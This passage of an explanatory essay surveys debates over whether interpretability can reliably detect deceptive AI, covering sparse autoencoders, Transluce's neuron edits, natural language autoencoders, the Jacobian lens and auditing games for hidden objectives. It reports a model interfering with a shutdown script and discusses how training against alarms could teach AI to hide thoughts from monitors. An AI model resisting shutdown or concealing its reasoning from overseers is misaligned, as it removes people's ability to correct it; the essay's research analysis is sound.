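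*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested dictionaries on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Anthropic had reported a similar figure for its 2024 dictionaries, which explained at least 65% of the variance. Real activations may differ from the artificial ones, but the result shows that explaining this much variance does little to guarantee that a dictionary has found the true features.

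### What a probe cannot replace

Marks thought DeepMind's experiment showed little about dictionaries, because even a perfect dictionary might not beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they use only a few sensible concepts, and the result counts against interpretability in general. He did not credit the probe's success to interpretability either, because using a probe only to sort prompts teaches nothing about how the model works.

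A DeepMind researcher replied that such a large gap still suggested the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts. Another reader pointed out that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the one in the test data. A dictionary that captured the model's concept accurately would then perform worse than a probe that had learned the test data's concept.

That reader's distinction matters for detecting deception. Researchers can easily collect labelled examples of harmful requests, but nobody has a collection of real plots by AI systems to disempower people. A probe trained on staged examples may not recognise a real one. Marks thought interpretability would be most valuable where developers cannot use data to isolate the thought they are worried about. His example was a model that might be giving either the answer it believes or the answer it expects people to believe.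 People will struggle to label which is which when they cannot check the answer. One reader doubted that this would be a problem in practice if developers put serious effort into creating the data.

Marks also doubted that a complete and highly accurate account of a model would be worth much more than a vague one. He argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should already be useful. Payor's standard implies the opposite, since a plan nobody has thought to look for could be in the part a vague account leaves out. Marks acknowledged that many people had valued dictionaries as a step towards listing everything in a model, and said they probably did have to lower their expectations.

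### Amodei's race

Amodei was more hopeful than the DeepMind team. He acknowledged that when an AI system summarises a document, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses the words it does, and he called this ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. But he wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track, and that the work on circuits and auditing made him feel it was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way".

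He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI, a check that would very probably find many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie and seek power. Developers would scan a model, change its training to address the problems they found, and scan it again, much as Olah had imagined in 2019. Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

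His account of the progress so far was generous. He wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a small fraction of the billion or more concepts that even a small model might contain. That is about 3%, but the 30 million seems to include the dead features in Anthropic's largest dictionary, which covered a single layer. Only about 12 million were live, which lowers the share to about 1%. He also wrote that a year earlier nobody could trace the thoughts of a neural network, and "today we can". Lindsey and colleagues, who did the tracing, had got satisfying results for a quarter of their prompts.

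Amodei's timetable supports the pessimists' case more than his description of the science does. In April 2025 he said he would "bet strongly" that a reliable scan for very advanced AI would exist within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He called this a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models.

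To win it, he asked companies and academics to put more people and money into interpretability. He asked governments to restrict exports of AI chips to China and to require AI companies to disclose their safety practices. He believed the export controls could give the United States and its allies a one- or two-year lead and that they could use part of it for interpretability before building the most powerful systems. If those systems were otherwise possible in 2027, a two-year delay would end in 2029, a year before the earliest date in his range. The plan therefore works only if the research speeds up or powerful AI arrives later than he feared.

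Amodei might reply that a scan does not have to be finished to be useful. He wrote that the race is not all or nothing and that every advance makes a good outcome more likely. That argument is reasonable for faults that developers can correct after a system is in use, but less convincing for the case Yudkowsky worries about, a system that could kill everyone the first time it got the chance.

### Potts on whether interpretability has helped

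Some critics of interpretability think that it will never work or isn't worth doing. Christopher Potts, a Stanford interpretability researcher, answered them that August in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He wrote it for a meeting on the field's next five years that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire were organising.

Potts rejected the claim that the best models are bound to be uninterpretable. He argued that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. He also disagreed with people who regard AI as engineering that can do without theory, since structural engineers need models of the wind. He answered another common complaint, that interpretability has not improved AI, by listing several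 cases in which it had. These included a 2013 study of image networks that led to a more accurate classifier, and newer types of language model that grew out of research on induction heads.

These replies are good reasons to think that interpretability is possible and worthwhile, but they do not show that it will come in time. Biologists are still working on the cell after centuries, and Potts gave no estimate of how long it would take to understand a large model. His success stories are also awkward for anyone who wants interpretability for safety, because in most of them studying a network helped people build a more capable one, which is what Soares and Payor had worried about.

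Potts left the objection about safety until last and called it the hardest-hitting. He was optimistic about the long run, but wrote that interpretability "has not really come close" to making AI safer for humans. His example was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a feature to find the cause. If his livelihood depended on judging how risky a model was, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams that try to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for when those tests stop working.

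### Nanda lowers his expectations

Amodei argued for interpretability partly because, like Yudkowsky, he did not trust an AI's behaviour to reveal deception. He compared testing for deception from the outside to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He thought people should examine a model's internal activity, which should be much harder for the model to fake.

Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, used to believe this argument. In a forum post responding to Amodei's essay, he wrote that the argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Even if a model isn't trying to hide its thoughts, superposition and the errors in today's tools make it hard to be confident that a particular thought is absent. Without a breakthrough, he did not expect either approach to become highly reliable, which he suggested might mean roughly a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

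That July he gave the podcast host Robert Wiblin an example of how easily a convincing experiment can mislead. Researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When someone asked how to get there, the model gave directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the old fact. Later work suggested that the old fact was still there and that the edit had only overridden it. If a user mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer Rome. Someone trying to delete knowledge of biological weapons from a model could likewise hide it and believe it was gone, and hidden knowledge is much easier to recover than deleted knowledge.

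Nanda also described a case that his team explained without interpretability tools. Researchers had seen a model interfere with a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was trying to finish the maths problems it had been given. When the team told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped interfering. Claude's false account of how it does addition shows that written reasoning can be misleading, and Nanda knew of similar cases. He thought the more important question was whether a model could carry out a complicated scheme without writing any of it down, which is much harder.

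Nanda had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, he now thought this hope was probably dead, and had gone from seeing interpretability as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He wanted researchers to try the simplest method first and to use interpretability as one of several safeguards, each of which might catch problems the others miss.

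Wiblin suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help a lot if other methods filled the gaps. At that rate, a check would miss a given concept about 19% of the time. Three independent safeguards that each missed 19% would all fail only 0.7% of the time, which is a large improvement but still short of 99.9% reliability. Real safeguards are unlikely to be independent, though. Running a tool again does not help with the 10% of concepts it never picks up, and a clever enough AI might look for behaviour that all the safeguards miss.

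Nanda and the pessimists therefore agree that interpretability alone will not provide a guarantee, but draw different conclusions about funding. Yudkowsky and Soares want more money for the field, although they expect it to be too late. Nanda expects it to be useful but thinks it is probably too popular compared with other AI safety research. He values partial reliability more than they do because he is thinking mainly of the first very powerful systems, which may be dangerous but will not be far beyond human understanding. Developers could make such systems considerably safer with tools that would fail against anything much smarter.

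In his forum post, Nanda found it very hard to see how anyone could reliably control an AI far more intelligent than its overseers, with interpretability or any other method, though he was unsure what a huge number of AI researchers might discover first. He thought people could rely on those AI researchers to find better methods, go ahead without reliable safeguards and improve the odds as much as possible, or not build superintelligence. MIRI was already urging governments to choose the last option.

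## 2025: the fullest pessimist account, in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the last of Nanda's three options. Interpretability takes up only part of two chapters. Chapter 2, "Grown, Not Crafted", explains why nobody understands current models. Chapter 11, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", is about the AI companies' plans for controlling superintelligence, including, according to *Resources for Chapter 11*, where interpretability fits in. Yudkowsky and Soares put most of the detail in their free online supplement, including their estimate of how far the field has come.

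### Weights and DNA

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's two authors think AI research has failed at an important goal, which was to discover how intelligence works and then build it. Aeronautical engineers take a similar approach when they study which shapes make good wings. When progress was slow, AI researchers turned to training, which adjusts billions of weights a little at a time until the model gives good answers. They can do this without understanding intelligence, just as a gardener can grow a plant without knowing anything about photosynthesis.

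The book compares a model's weights to DNA. Biologists can link some genes to particular traits, but they cannot predict how a person will behave by reading their DNA. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI engineers know even less about how weights produce behaviour. Mowshowitz agrees in his *Book Review* (2025). He writes that people can tell from the weights that a model has 405 billion parameters, as they can tell from DNA that someone has blue eyes, but have made little progress beyond such basics. Nanda also describes models as grown rather than designed in his interview with 80,000 Hours, so this part of the book is common ground.

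Unlike biologists studying a person, AI researchers can read every number in a model, change one, and run the same prompt again. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this great advantage in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, but they find it discouraging that biologists still know more about living things than AI researchers know about AI. They attribute part of this gap to the age and funding of the two fields, and also take it as a sign that interpretability is hard.

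Yudkowsky and Soares's own figures suggest that funding could explain a lot. They guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much money as work on making AI more capable. If so, interpretability researchers had, on average, about a tenth as much money each as people working on capabilities.

### Which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11?

The supplement includes Yudkowsky's account of a demonstration by Transluce, an independent research laboratory run by friends and acquaintances of the book's authors. As of December 2024, the authors considered the demonstration one of the most amazing feats of interpretability they had seen. People had recently noticed that language models tended to get a simple question about decimals wrong, and Transluce used its tools to find out why.

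1. The researchers took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, and recorded which texts made each of its neurons most active.
2. They trained another AI to summarise these texts, which gave each neuron a short description in English.
3. They asked Llama whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and it chose 9.11.
4. They looked up the neurons that had been strongly active, especially on the word "bigger". Some of the descriptions mentioned the attacks of 11 September 2001, dates in general, or Bible verses.
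5. They suppressed the neurons for dates and Bible verses, and Llama gave the right answer.

The explanation makes sense, since 11 September comes after 9 September and verse 11 comes after verse 9.

Transluce's published material supports this account, with small differences. Its example used 9.8 instead of 9.9. Yudkowsky writes that Transluce gathered data on every place where an activation might appear, but the published database covers only the 458,752 neurons in one kind of component and leaves out the attention components. On Transluce's automated quality measure, the AI's descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for human-written descriptions of a sample of the neurons. *Introducing Transluce* presents the tool as one of three early demonstrations of a larger plan for teams of AI agents to explore other AI systems and report back to people.

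The corrected answer suggests those neurons helped cause the mistake. But the question has only two possible answers, so anything that changed Llama's first answer could have corrected it. One way to check is to suppress the same number of unrelated neurons and see whether Llama still gets it wrong. The neurons may also have meanings that a label like "Bible verses" leaves out.

A user's comment on *Introducing Transluce* reports a similar case without this two-answer problem. When asked how many times the letter R appears in "berry", Llama said zero. Transluce's tool showed active groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. The user suppressed them, and Llama correctly answered two. This was one person's test of one prompt, but a disruption is less likely to produce the right number by luck than to reverse a choice between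 two options.

Yudkowsky applauded as soon as the demonstration ended. He had never seen anyone "directly debug an LLM thought", though he acknowledged that someone might have done so already. Anthropic had arguably come close in May 2024, when its researchers increased the activation of a feature in Claude and the model stopped falsely claiming to have forgotten a word.

He also kept in mind that the same mistake would be trivial to fix in a five-line program. A program would make it by splitting each number at the decimal point and comparing the second parts as whole numbers, because 11 is more than 9. A programmer would soon find the faulty line and could see what else depended on it. Transluce's researchers needed months of work and a lot of ingenuity to find the neurons, and a description of a neuron doesn't cover everything it does. Leaving those neurons suppressed might have made Llama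 worse at questions about dates or scripture.

Yudkowsky said that knowing roughly which topics go with many neurons is different from knowing everything about what one neuron means. He added that the demonstration brought nobody closer to explaining how language models talk like people, an ability AI lacked for decades.

### The Deep Blue standard

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with Deep Blue, the chess program whose engineers could explain every number in it and could have predicted, with some confidence, how changing one would affect its play. Yudkowsky and Soares write that all interpretability research so far has achieved less than a thousandth of this understanding. They acknowledge that they didn't calculate that figure but stand by it.

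Deep Blue shows what engineers normally expect to know about a machine, but making an AI safe may not require knowing this much. Even Deep Blue's engineers could not have worked out its moves without running it, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. They did know its goal and how it chose between moves. That is much closer to what people want to know about a dangerous AI, and they might learn it without knowing what every number in it means.

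Another part of the supplement gives a reason to think so. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. To understand how it works, someone needs to learn about the gears, not quantum fields. They use this example to argue that knowledge of a model's weights and training is too low-level. By the same reasoning, an auditor might be able to ignore most of a model's individual numbers, just as an engineer who understands the gears can ignore the individual atoms. But nobody has yet found the equivalent of gears for a whole language model, so this objection lowers the standard without showing that researchers can meet it.

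Biology is also useful long before it is complete. The supplement compares present-day alignment research to medicine based on the four humours, whose doctors could never have cured rabies, and points out that modern doctors can easily treat it soon after a bite. But Louis Pasteur's rabies vaccine worked in 1885, before anyone had identified the virus. Pasteur knew much more than a medieval doctor but far less than a modern virologist. The authors can reply that he tested his methods on animals first and that a failure would have killed one patient. They don't dispute that partial knowledge can help, but they argue that people can't improve it by trial and error when one error kills everyone.

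Some people are more hopeful about reaching something like the Deep Blue standard. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an author at the interpretability company Goodfire rejects the idea that AI must be a black box and believes that people can build leading systems they understand. Goodfire has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The belief is also compatible with the book's claim that nobody can build such systems yet.

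### A fiftieth, or a five-thousandth

The guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way along refers to what researchers would need to "tackle the big problems in AI", which is a different standard from Deep Blue-level understanding. If the two figures share a scale, a field with less than a thousandth of Deep Blue-level understanding would, at the hopeful end of the range, need 50 times what it has now, which is still less than a twentieth of the Deep Blue level. So even on the authors' own figures, complete understanding may not be necessary.

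It is hard to know whether the two figures share a scale, because the book gives no unit for its guess and does not derive it from anything. The comparison depends heavily on the unit chosen. Anthropic's largest dictionary covered about 1% of Amodei's billion concepts, which falls within the book's range, but circuit tracing succeeded on about a quarter of prompts, which is far outside it. Neither result measures how well researchers could detect a plan to deceive them.

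The guess also does not say how long the rest would take. A 50-fold improvement is about 5.6 doublings, and a 5,000-fold improvement is about 12.3. If understanding grew by doubling, the remaining time would depend on the doubling time:

| Understanding doubles every | Time to improve 50-fold | Time to improve 5,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 years | 6.1 years |
| 1 year | 5.6 years | 12.3 years |
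| 2 years | 11.3 years | 24.6 years |

In April 2025 Amodei expected a reliable scan within five to ten years. If progress doubled every year, the field would reach that goal within his forecast at the hopeful end of the pessimists' range, and about two years after it at the other end. The two sides could therefore agree about the speed of the research and still disagree about whether it is fast enough. But nobody has measured a doubling time, and progress may not be exponential. If the field took ten years to get a fiftieth of the way and kept adding the same amount each year, it would need another 490 years.

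Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the amount of understanding needed to grow. Each new generation of models is usually much more complex than the last, so they find it hard to see interpretability ever catching up at its current pace. If researchers' understanding doubles every year while the amount they need doubles every two years, the gap halves only every two years, which gives the times in the last row of the table. If both double at the same rate, the gap never closes.

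However, more complex models may not require proportionately more work from people. Olah expected concepts to become clearer as models improved, at least up to roughly human ability. Better AI can also do more of the work, and Transluce's founders want their agents to learn from the size of the systems they explore. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI monitors will solve the problem. They expect weak monitors to struggle with anything that baffles the best human scientists, and they think any AI smart enough to succeed would probably be dangerous itself.

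This argument is plausible for a system that must understand a superintelligence. It is weaker for routine work such as describing neurons. Transluce used an AI to write almost half a million neuron descriptions, and that AI endangered nobody. But nobody knows how far such work can go before it requires an AI that people cannot trust.

Nanda is more pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares in one respect. They describe the field as very far from its goal, which implies that the goal can be reached. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he suspects that human scientists will never make interpretability truly reliable, no matter how much progress they make, though he calls this a very strong statement and is not that confident in it.

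### The billion dollars

Yudkowsky and Soares write that about ten years earlier they told a major philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way. The foundation did not do so. They say they would give the same advice today. This is their own recollection, and they don't name the foundation.

Their reasons were practical. They thought outsiders could expand interpretability much more easily than MIRI's own research, because established scientists could move into the field and do good work if paid enough. They also thought a foundation could more easily tell whether the work was good. In a footnote they add that these scientists would have credentials that large organisations recognise, so the foundation would avoid the problem of "giving money to weirdos".

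This helps explain how Yudkowsky could support the idea and still doubt, in 2021, that more money would help alignment research as a whole. If people can recognise good interpretability research, the field is an exception. But that would still leave it far from a solution, and Yudkowsky and Soares never claim that a billion dollars would have been enough.

Other critics have been harsher about the research. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott wrote that companies and institutes had spent millions of dollars over a decade and a half on findings that caused brief excitement, and that none had "stood the test of time". One of their examples is work on image networks, where single neurons seemed to respond to things like whiskers but often turned out to respond to several unrelated things as well. Yudkowsky and Soares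 also expect the field to fall short, but they call its researchers heroes.

Charbel-Raphaël also attacked the case for interpretability in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, but in a later review of the post he wrote that he now considered progress more feasible, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods that read and steer a model along chosen directions. He still saw big problems with autoencoders and stood by what he had said about the field's priorities.

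### Seeing a problem and fixing it

Yudkowsky and Soares say that people in the AI industry, including some lab heads, have often told them that a model cannot deceive anyone whose tools can read its mind. Their argument is that an AI would have to think at least once that deceiving its operators would be useful, and the operators could catch that thought.

In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, part of the supplement for chapter 11, they reply that nobody can read an AI's thoughts yet, and that it will probably get harder as AIs become smarter and their thoughts less familiar. But most of their argument is about what happens if it works. If a thought sets off an alarm, engineers might retrain the AI until the alarm stops, which could teach the AI to hide the thought, as Yudkowsky had argued in *AGI Ruin*.

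The supplement adds a reason to expect the thought to come back. The authors believe that a mature AI will have different preferences from its operators, so it really would get more of what it wants by working against them. An AI that is good at noticing other opportunities will tend to notice this one too. Training it to ignore the opportunity would mean keeping it from recognizing something true, while leaving intact the general ability it used to find it.

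This argument depends on a premise about the AI's preferences, which the book supports by comparing training with evolution. Evolution favoured people who liked sweet food because such food gave them energy, but people later invented sweeteners that provide none. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for Lawfare, Jakub Kraus replies that no engineer was watching over evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, check how it is going, set clever tests and make changes. Interpretability would let them see more during those pauses. If an auditor found an unintended preference of this kind halfway through training, developers could try to correct it before the AI was capable enough to hide it.

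Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that finding such a preference doesn't tell anyone how to replace it with a better one. When they started working on alignment, before today's training methods dominated AI, they thought people would probably learn how intelligence works by building it, and they expected alignment to be difficult even so. Reading a model's thoughts would give developers less than that understanding of the whole mind, so it would only bring them closer to a problem that already looked hard.

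Their example is hallucination, models' tendency to make up answers and state them confidently. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, one hope for interpretability was that researchers could find and redesign the circuits responsible for hallucination, dishonesty and other faults. Yudkowsky and Soares write that no engineer is anywhere near understanding exactly which mechanisms cause hallucination, and that none can remove just those mechanisms.

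The first half of that claim looks too strong. On an O'Reilly podcast, Emmanuel Ameisen, who worked on Anthropic's circuit tracing, described a mechanism that seems to cause some hallucinations. By default, Claude tends to reply that it doesn't know, but features that represent familiar people or things can suppress this reply. Claude may then make something up when it recognises a name but lacks the fact it needs. This is only part of an explanation for one family of models, and it has not enabled anyone to remove the fault, so the second half of the claim, which matters more to the book's argument, still holds.

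Potts, the Stanford researcher, was frustrated by the view that interpretability can only be analysis. Transluce's demonstration supports him in a small way, because finding the neurons led directly to a correction. But it corrected only one answer, and the researchers already knew the right one. Giving a model the right goals would require a change that holds in situations nobody has tested, including ones where the model could benefit from behaving badly.

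### Measuring a hull

In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI companies to OceanGate, which took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. OceanGate fitted its carbon-fibre submersible with sensors and told critics that these would warn of any weakness in the hull. The company fired its director of marine operations after he warned in January 2018 that the design was unsafe and that monitoring was not enough, because the hull could fail within milliseconds.

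On 15 July 2022, passengers on OceanGate's submersible heard a loud bang as it ascended, and its sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The submersible made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded on 18 June 2023, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that measurements are of little use without a theory of which readings are dangerous. They think AI researchers lack such a theory, since nobody can predict how a model's thoughts and drives will change as it becomes smarter.

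The case also supports a more hopeful conclusion. The sensors detected the damage 11 months before the hull failed, so a rule to retire the hull after any permanent change in strain would have saved the people aboard, even if nobody could explain the change. AI developers could adopt a similar rule for their alarms. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that companies would follow it, and better interpretability would not settle whether they would. Unlike a hull, an AI might also learn to avoid triggering the sensors.

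Even a good rule has to be based on experience with weaker systems. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* repeats the warning from *AGI Ruin* that lessons from those systems may fail on the first dangerous one, and compares this to testing a spacecraft on Earth when it has to survive near Mars. Kraus objects that the book doesn't make clear why it expects such a sharp break between weaker systems and dangerous ones. If AI improves gradually, developers could keep applying what they learned from one generation to the next.

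Interpretability is probably not Nanda's first choice even for the first very powerful systems, because he thinks reading a model's written reasoning is an easier place to start. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that written reasoning is far easier to read than activations, but they warn that an AI has many other places to hide its thoughts.

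## 2026: tools that put a model's internal states into words

In 2026 Anthropic and other groups published tools that try to put a model's activations into words, either as English sentences or as a short list of words the model is inclined to produce. Anthropic used several of these tools to assess Claude Mythos Preview, which it at first withheld from the public. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, releasing it to everyone would have given attackers unknown security flaws in essentially all the software on Earth.

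Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the field that September. In his account, the dictionaries of 2023 caused great excitement, but by 2024 and 2025 "everyone was back to feeling confused and miserable". Different teams had made different dictionaries for the same model, and features had turned out vaguer than their labels suggested. Researchers then stopped looking for a single correct technique and tried whatever seemed useful, and Alexander thinks the field is starting to feel exciting again. But most of the new tools describe what a model's activations contain, not how the model computes with that information.

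### Describing an activation in English

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words. Researchers can train it on questions whose answers they already know, such as what a hidden instruction told the other model to do. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this works only where someone can find out the right answer. The verbalizer then has to generalise from those cases to all the others.

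Their own method, the natural language autoencoder, needs no answers. It uses two networks, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both of which start as copies of the model under study.

1. The researchers take an activation, h, from one token in a middle-to-late layer of the model.
2. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt in which h stands in for one of the tokens, and writes a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces an activation, ĥ.
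4. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that makes the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small, and adjusts the reconstructor to make it smaller still.

At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never encountered an activation in place of a word. The team therefore started by training both networks on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. After this training, the reconstructor typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised the figure to between 60% and 80%. For example, if always guessing the average activation gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the reconstructor has explained 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 70%, of the variance. The variance explained grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each tenfold increase in steps adds roughly the same amount.

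As with a sparse autoencoder, no term in the formula measures meaning, so the text could in principle become a code that only the two networks can read. Training starts from summaries and penalises the verbalizer for drifting too far from them, which keeps the text in readable English but does not ensure that it is true.

The team tested the method on the couplet about the rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the verbalizer's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations and added the difference to Claude's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

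The same explanation quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt contains no such line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this confabulation. They found that invented details usually fit the theme of the text, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens, so they look for repeated themes when they read explanations. An invented claim about what the model is planning is much harder to catch than an invented quotation, which anyone can check against the prompt.

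In one case, the method helped find the cause of a real fault, which nobody at Anthropic had known beforehand. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. In the Russian case, the explanations repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian, well before any Russian appeared in the answer. The prompt mentioned vodka, but Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They searched the training data and found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

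Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary for the public, also reports a new round of the auditing game, in which AI auditors with access to the method identified the model's hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors using other tools. The auditors did not have the model's training data, and the team had trained the autoencoder on ordinary text. In Anthropic's earlier experiments, interpretability tools had helped auditors win by leading them to the training data behind the odd behaviour. In a real case, such data might be very rare or might not exist.

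But the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. If attempts were independent, about five would give an even chance of at least one success, and someone would have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for every activation. Anthropic considers it impractical for monitoring a whole training run.

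### Identifying an activation without describing it

Some critics think the text from these autoencoders can identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed nearly the same method. His system's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better. Chalnev concluded that the retrieval score mostly confirmed that the cycle was working, "not that the descriptions are good".

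*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the reconstructor builds its copy from its own state after reading a prompt that contains the description. The original model was reading different text, so its state was different. Training scores how closely the copy matches the original state, so a description can score well by prompting the reconstructor effectively even if it explains little.

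The text may also reflect the verbalizer's knowledge instead of that of the model under study. Because the verbalizer is a capable language model, it may draw a conclusion that the model under study never drew if an activation contains enough information about a passage. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues that some results show that explanations draw on the verbalizer's own processing. Under the paper's definitions, a tool that reads a model's internal states can outperform a person reading the transcript only on information that the transcript does not contain, such as a secret the model learned during training.

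Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tested such a case in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), using models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the activations of the original model, which had no secret, from those of the trained model and verbalized the difference rather than the trained model's activations themselves. The secret word appeared in the resulting text for most of the models. This is better evidence than the retrieval score because the word could not be inferred from the conversation. However, the method needs a version of the model from before it learned the secret, and if a goal developed gradually over training, there may be no obvious version to subtract.

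The experiments in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also favour the method. The researchers gave the small open model Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language. They then asked again, replacing each document with the verbalizer's descriptions of four to eight of Qwen's activations on it. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the document. The activations must therefore contain usable information that the model does not give when asked. The experiment doesn't show whether the model ever uses that information, the same gap Sharkey and colleagues pointed out for linear probes.

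### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which introduced the Jacobian lens. The lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later, and it does not need a second trained network. A Jacobian is a table that records how a tiny change in each number in one set affects each number in another.

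1. On each of a thousand prompts, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in each activation at a given layer would change the activations at the last layer, for the same token and all later ones.
2. They average these tables over all the tokens and prompts, which gives one table, J, for each layer.
3. To read a new activation, h, they multiply it by J. The result estimates what h would typically contribute to the last layer.
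4. They apply the model's own final step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the reading.

The averaging removes links that exist only in a particular context. Alexander's example is a British text about the Napoleonic Wars, in which the concept of an enemy makes the word "France" more likely. Suppose that pushing the activations towards "enemy" raises the score for "France" by 0.9 on that prompt and does nothing on the other 999. The average is 0.0009, which hardly affects the reading. If pushing towards the concept of France raises the score by 0.8 on 900 of the 1,000 prompts, the average is 0.72.

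Each word in the vocabulary has a direction at each layer, and researchers can use two of these directions to swap concepts. If an activation measures 3.0 for France and 0.2 for China, they set France to 0.2 and China to 3.0 and leave the parts of the activation at right angles to both directions unchanged. When asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, Claude normally answers the euro. The lens shows "France", though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. After the researchers swap France for China, Claude answers the yuan. In another experiment, the researchers inserted a concept while asking Claude what it was thinking about, and Claude named it.

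Anthropic's researchers did something similar in 2025 when they swapped Texas for California. The new result is still stronger evidence than Golden Gate Claude, because a swap reuses strengths already present in the activation, while the Golden Gate experiment forced a feature to ten times its maximum.

Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations that the lens can read the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents the comparison to the public, and its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains invited comments from outside experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas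 Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory.

The more important claim for safety is that, with the J-space suppressed, Claude struggled with more complex reasoning that it had not written out, though it could still write fluently and make many routine inferences. Nanda had said in 2025 that the important question was whether a model could carry out a complicated scheme without writing any of it down. If complicated reasoning has to pass through a space that people can read, such a scheme would leave traces there.

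For a typical concept, only 6% to 7% of the variance of its direction lies in the J-space, so the lens misses most of what represents the concept. This does not mean that 93% of Claude's reasoning is hidden. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The basic lens also covers only concepts that a single token can name, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. A harmful habit that needs no complicated reasoning might never appear in its readings.

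Neither the lens nor the autoencoders can settle Yudkowsky's claim that a model's thoughts are very alien. The lens can output only words from the model's vocabulary, and the verbalizer writes English, so both would produce familiar words even if the model's concepts were strange. Evidence of alien concepts would have to come from what the tools miss, such as the 20% to 40% of variance that the autoencoders leave unexplained, and nobody knows what that part contains.

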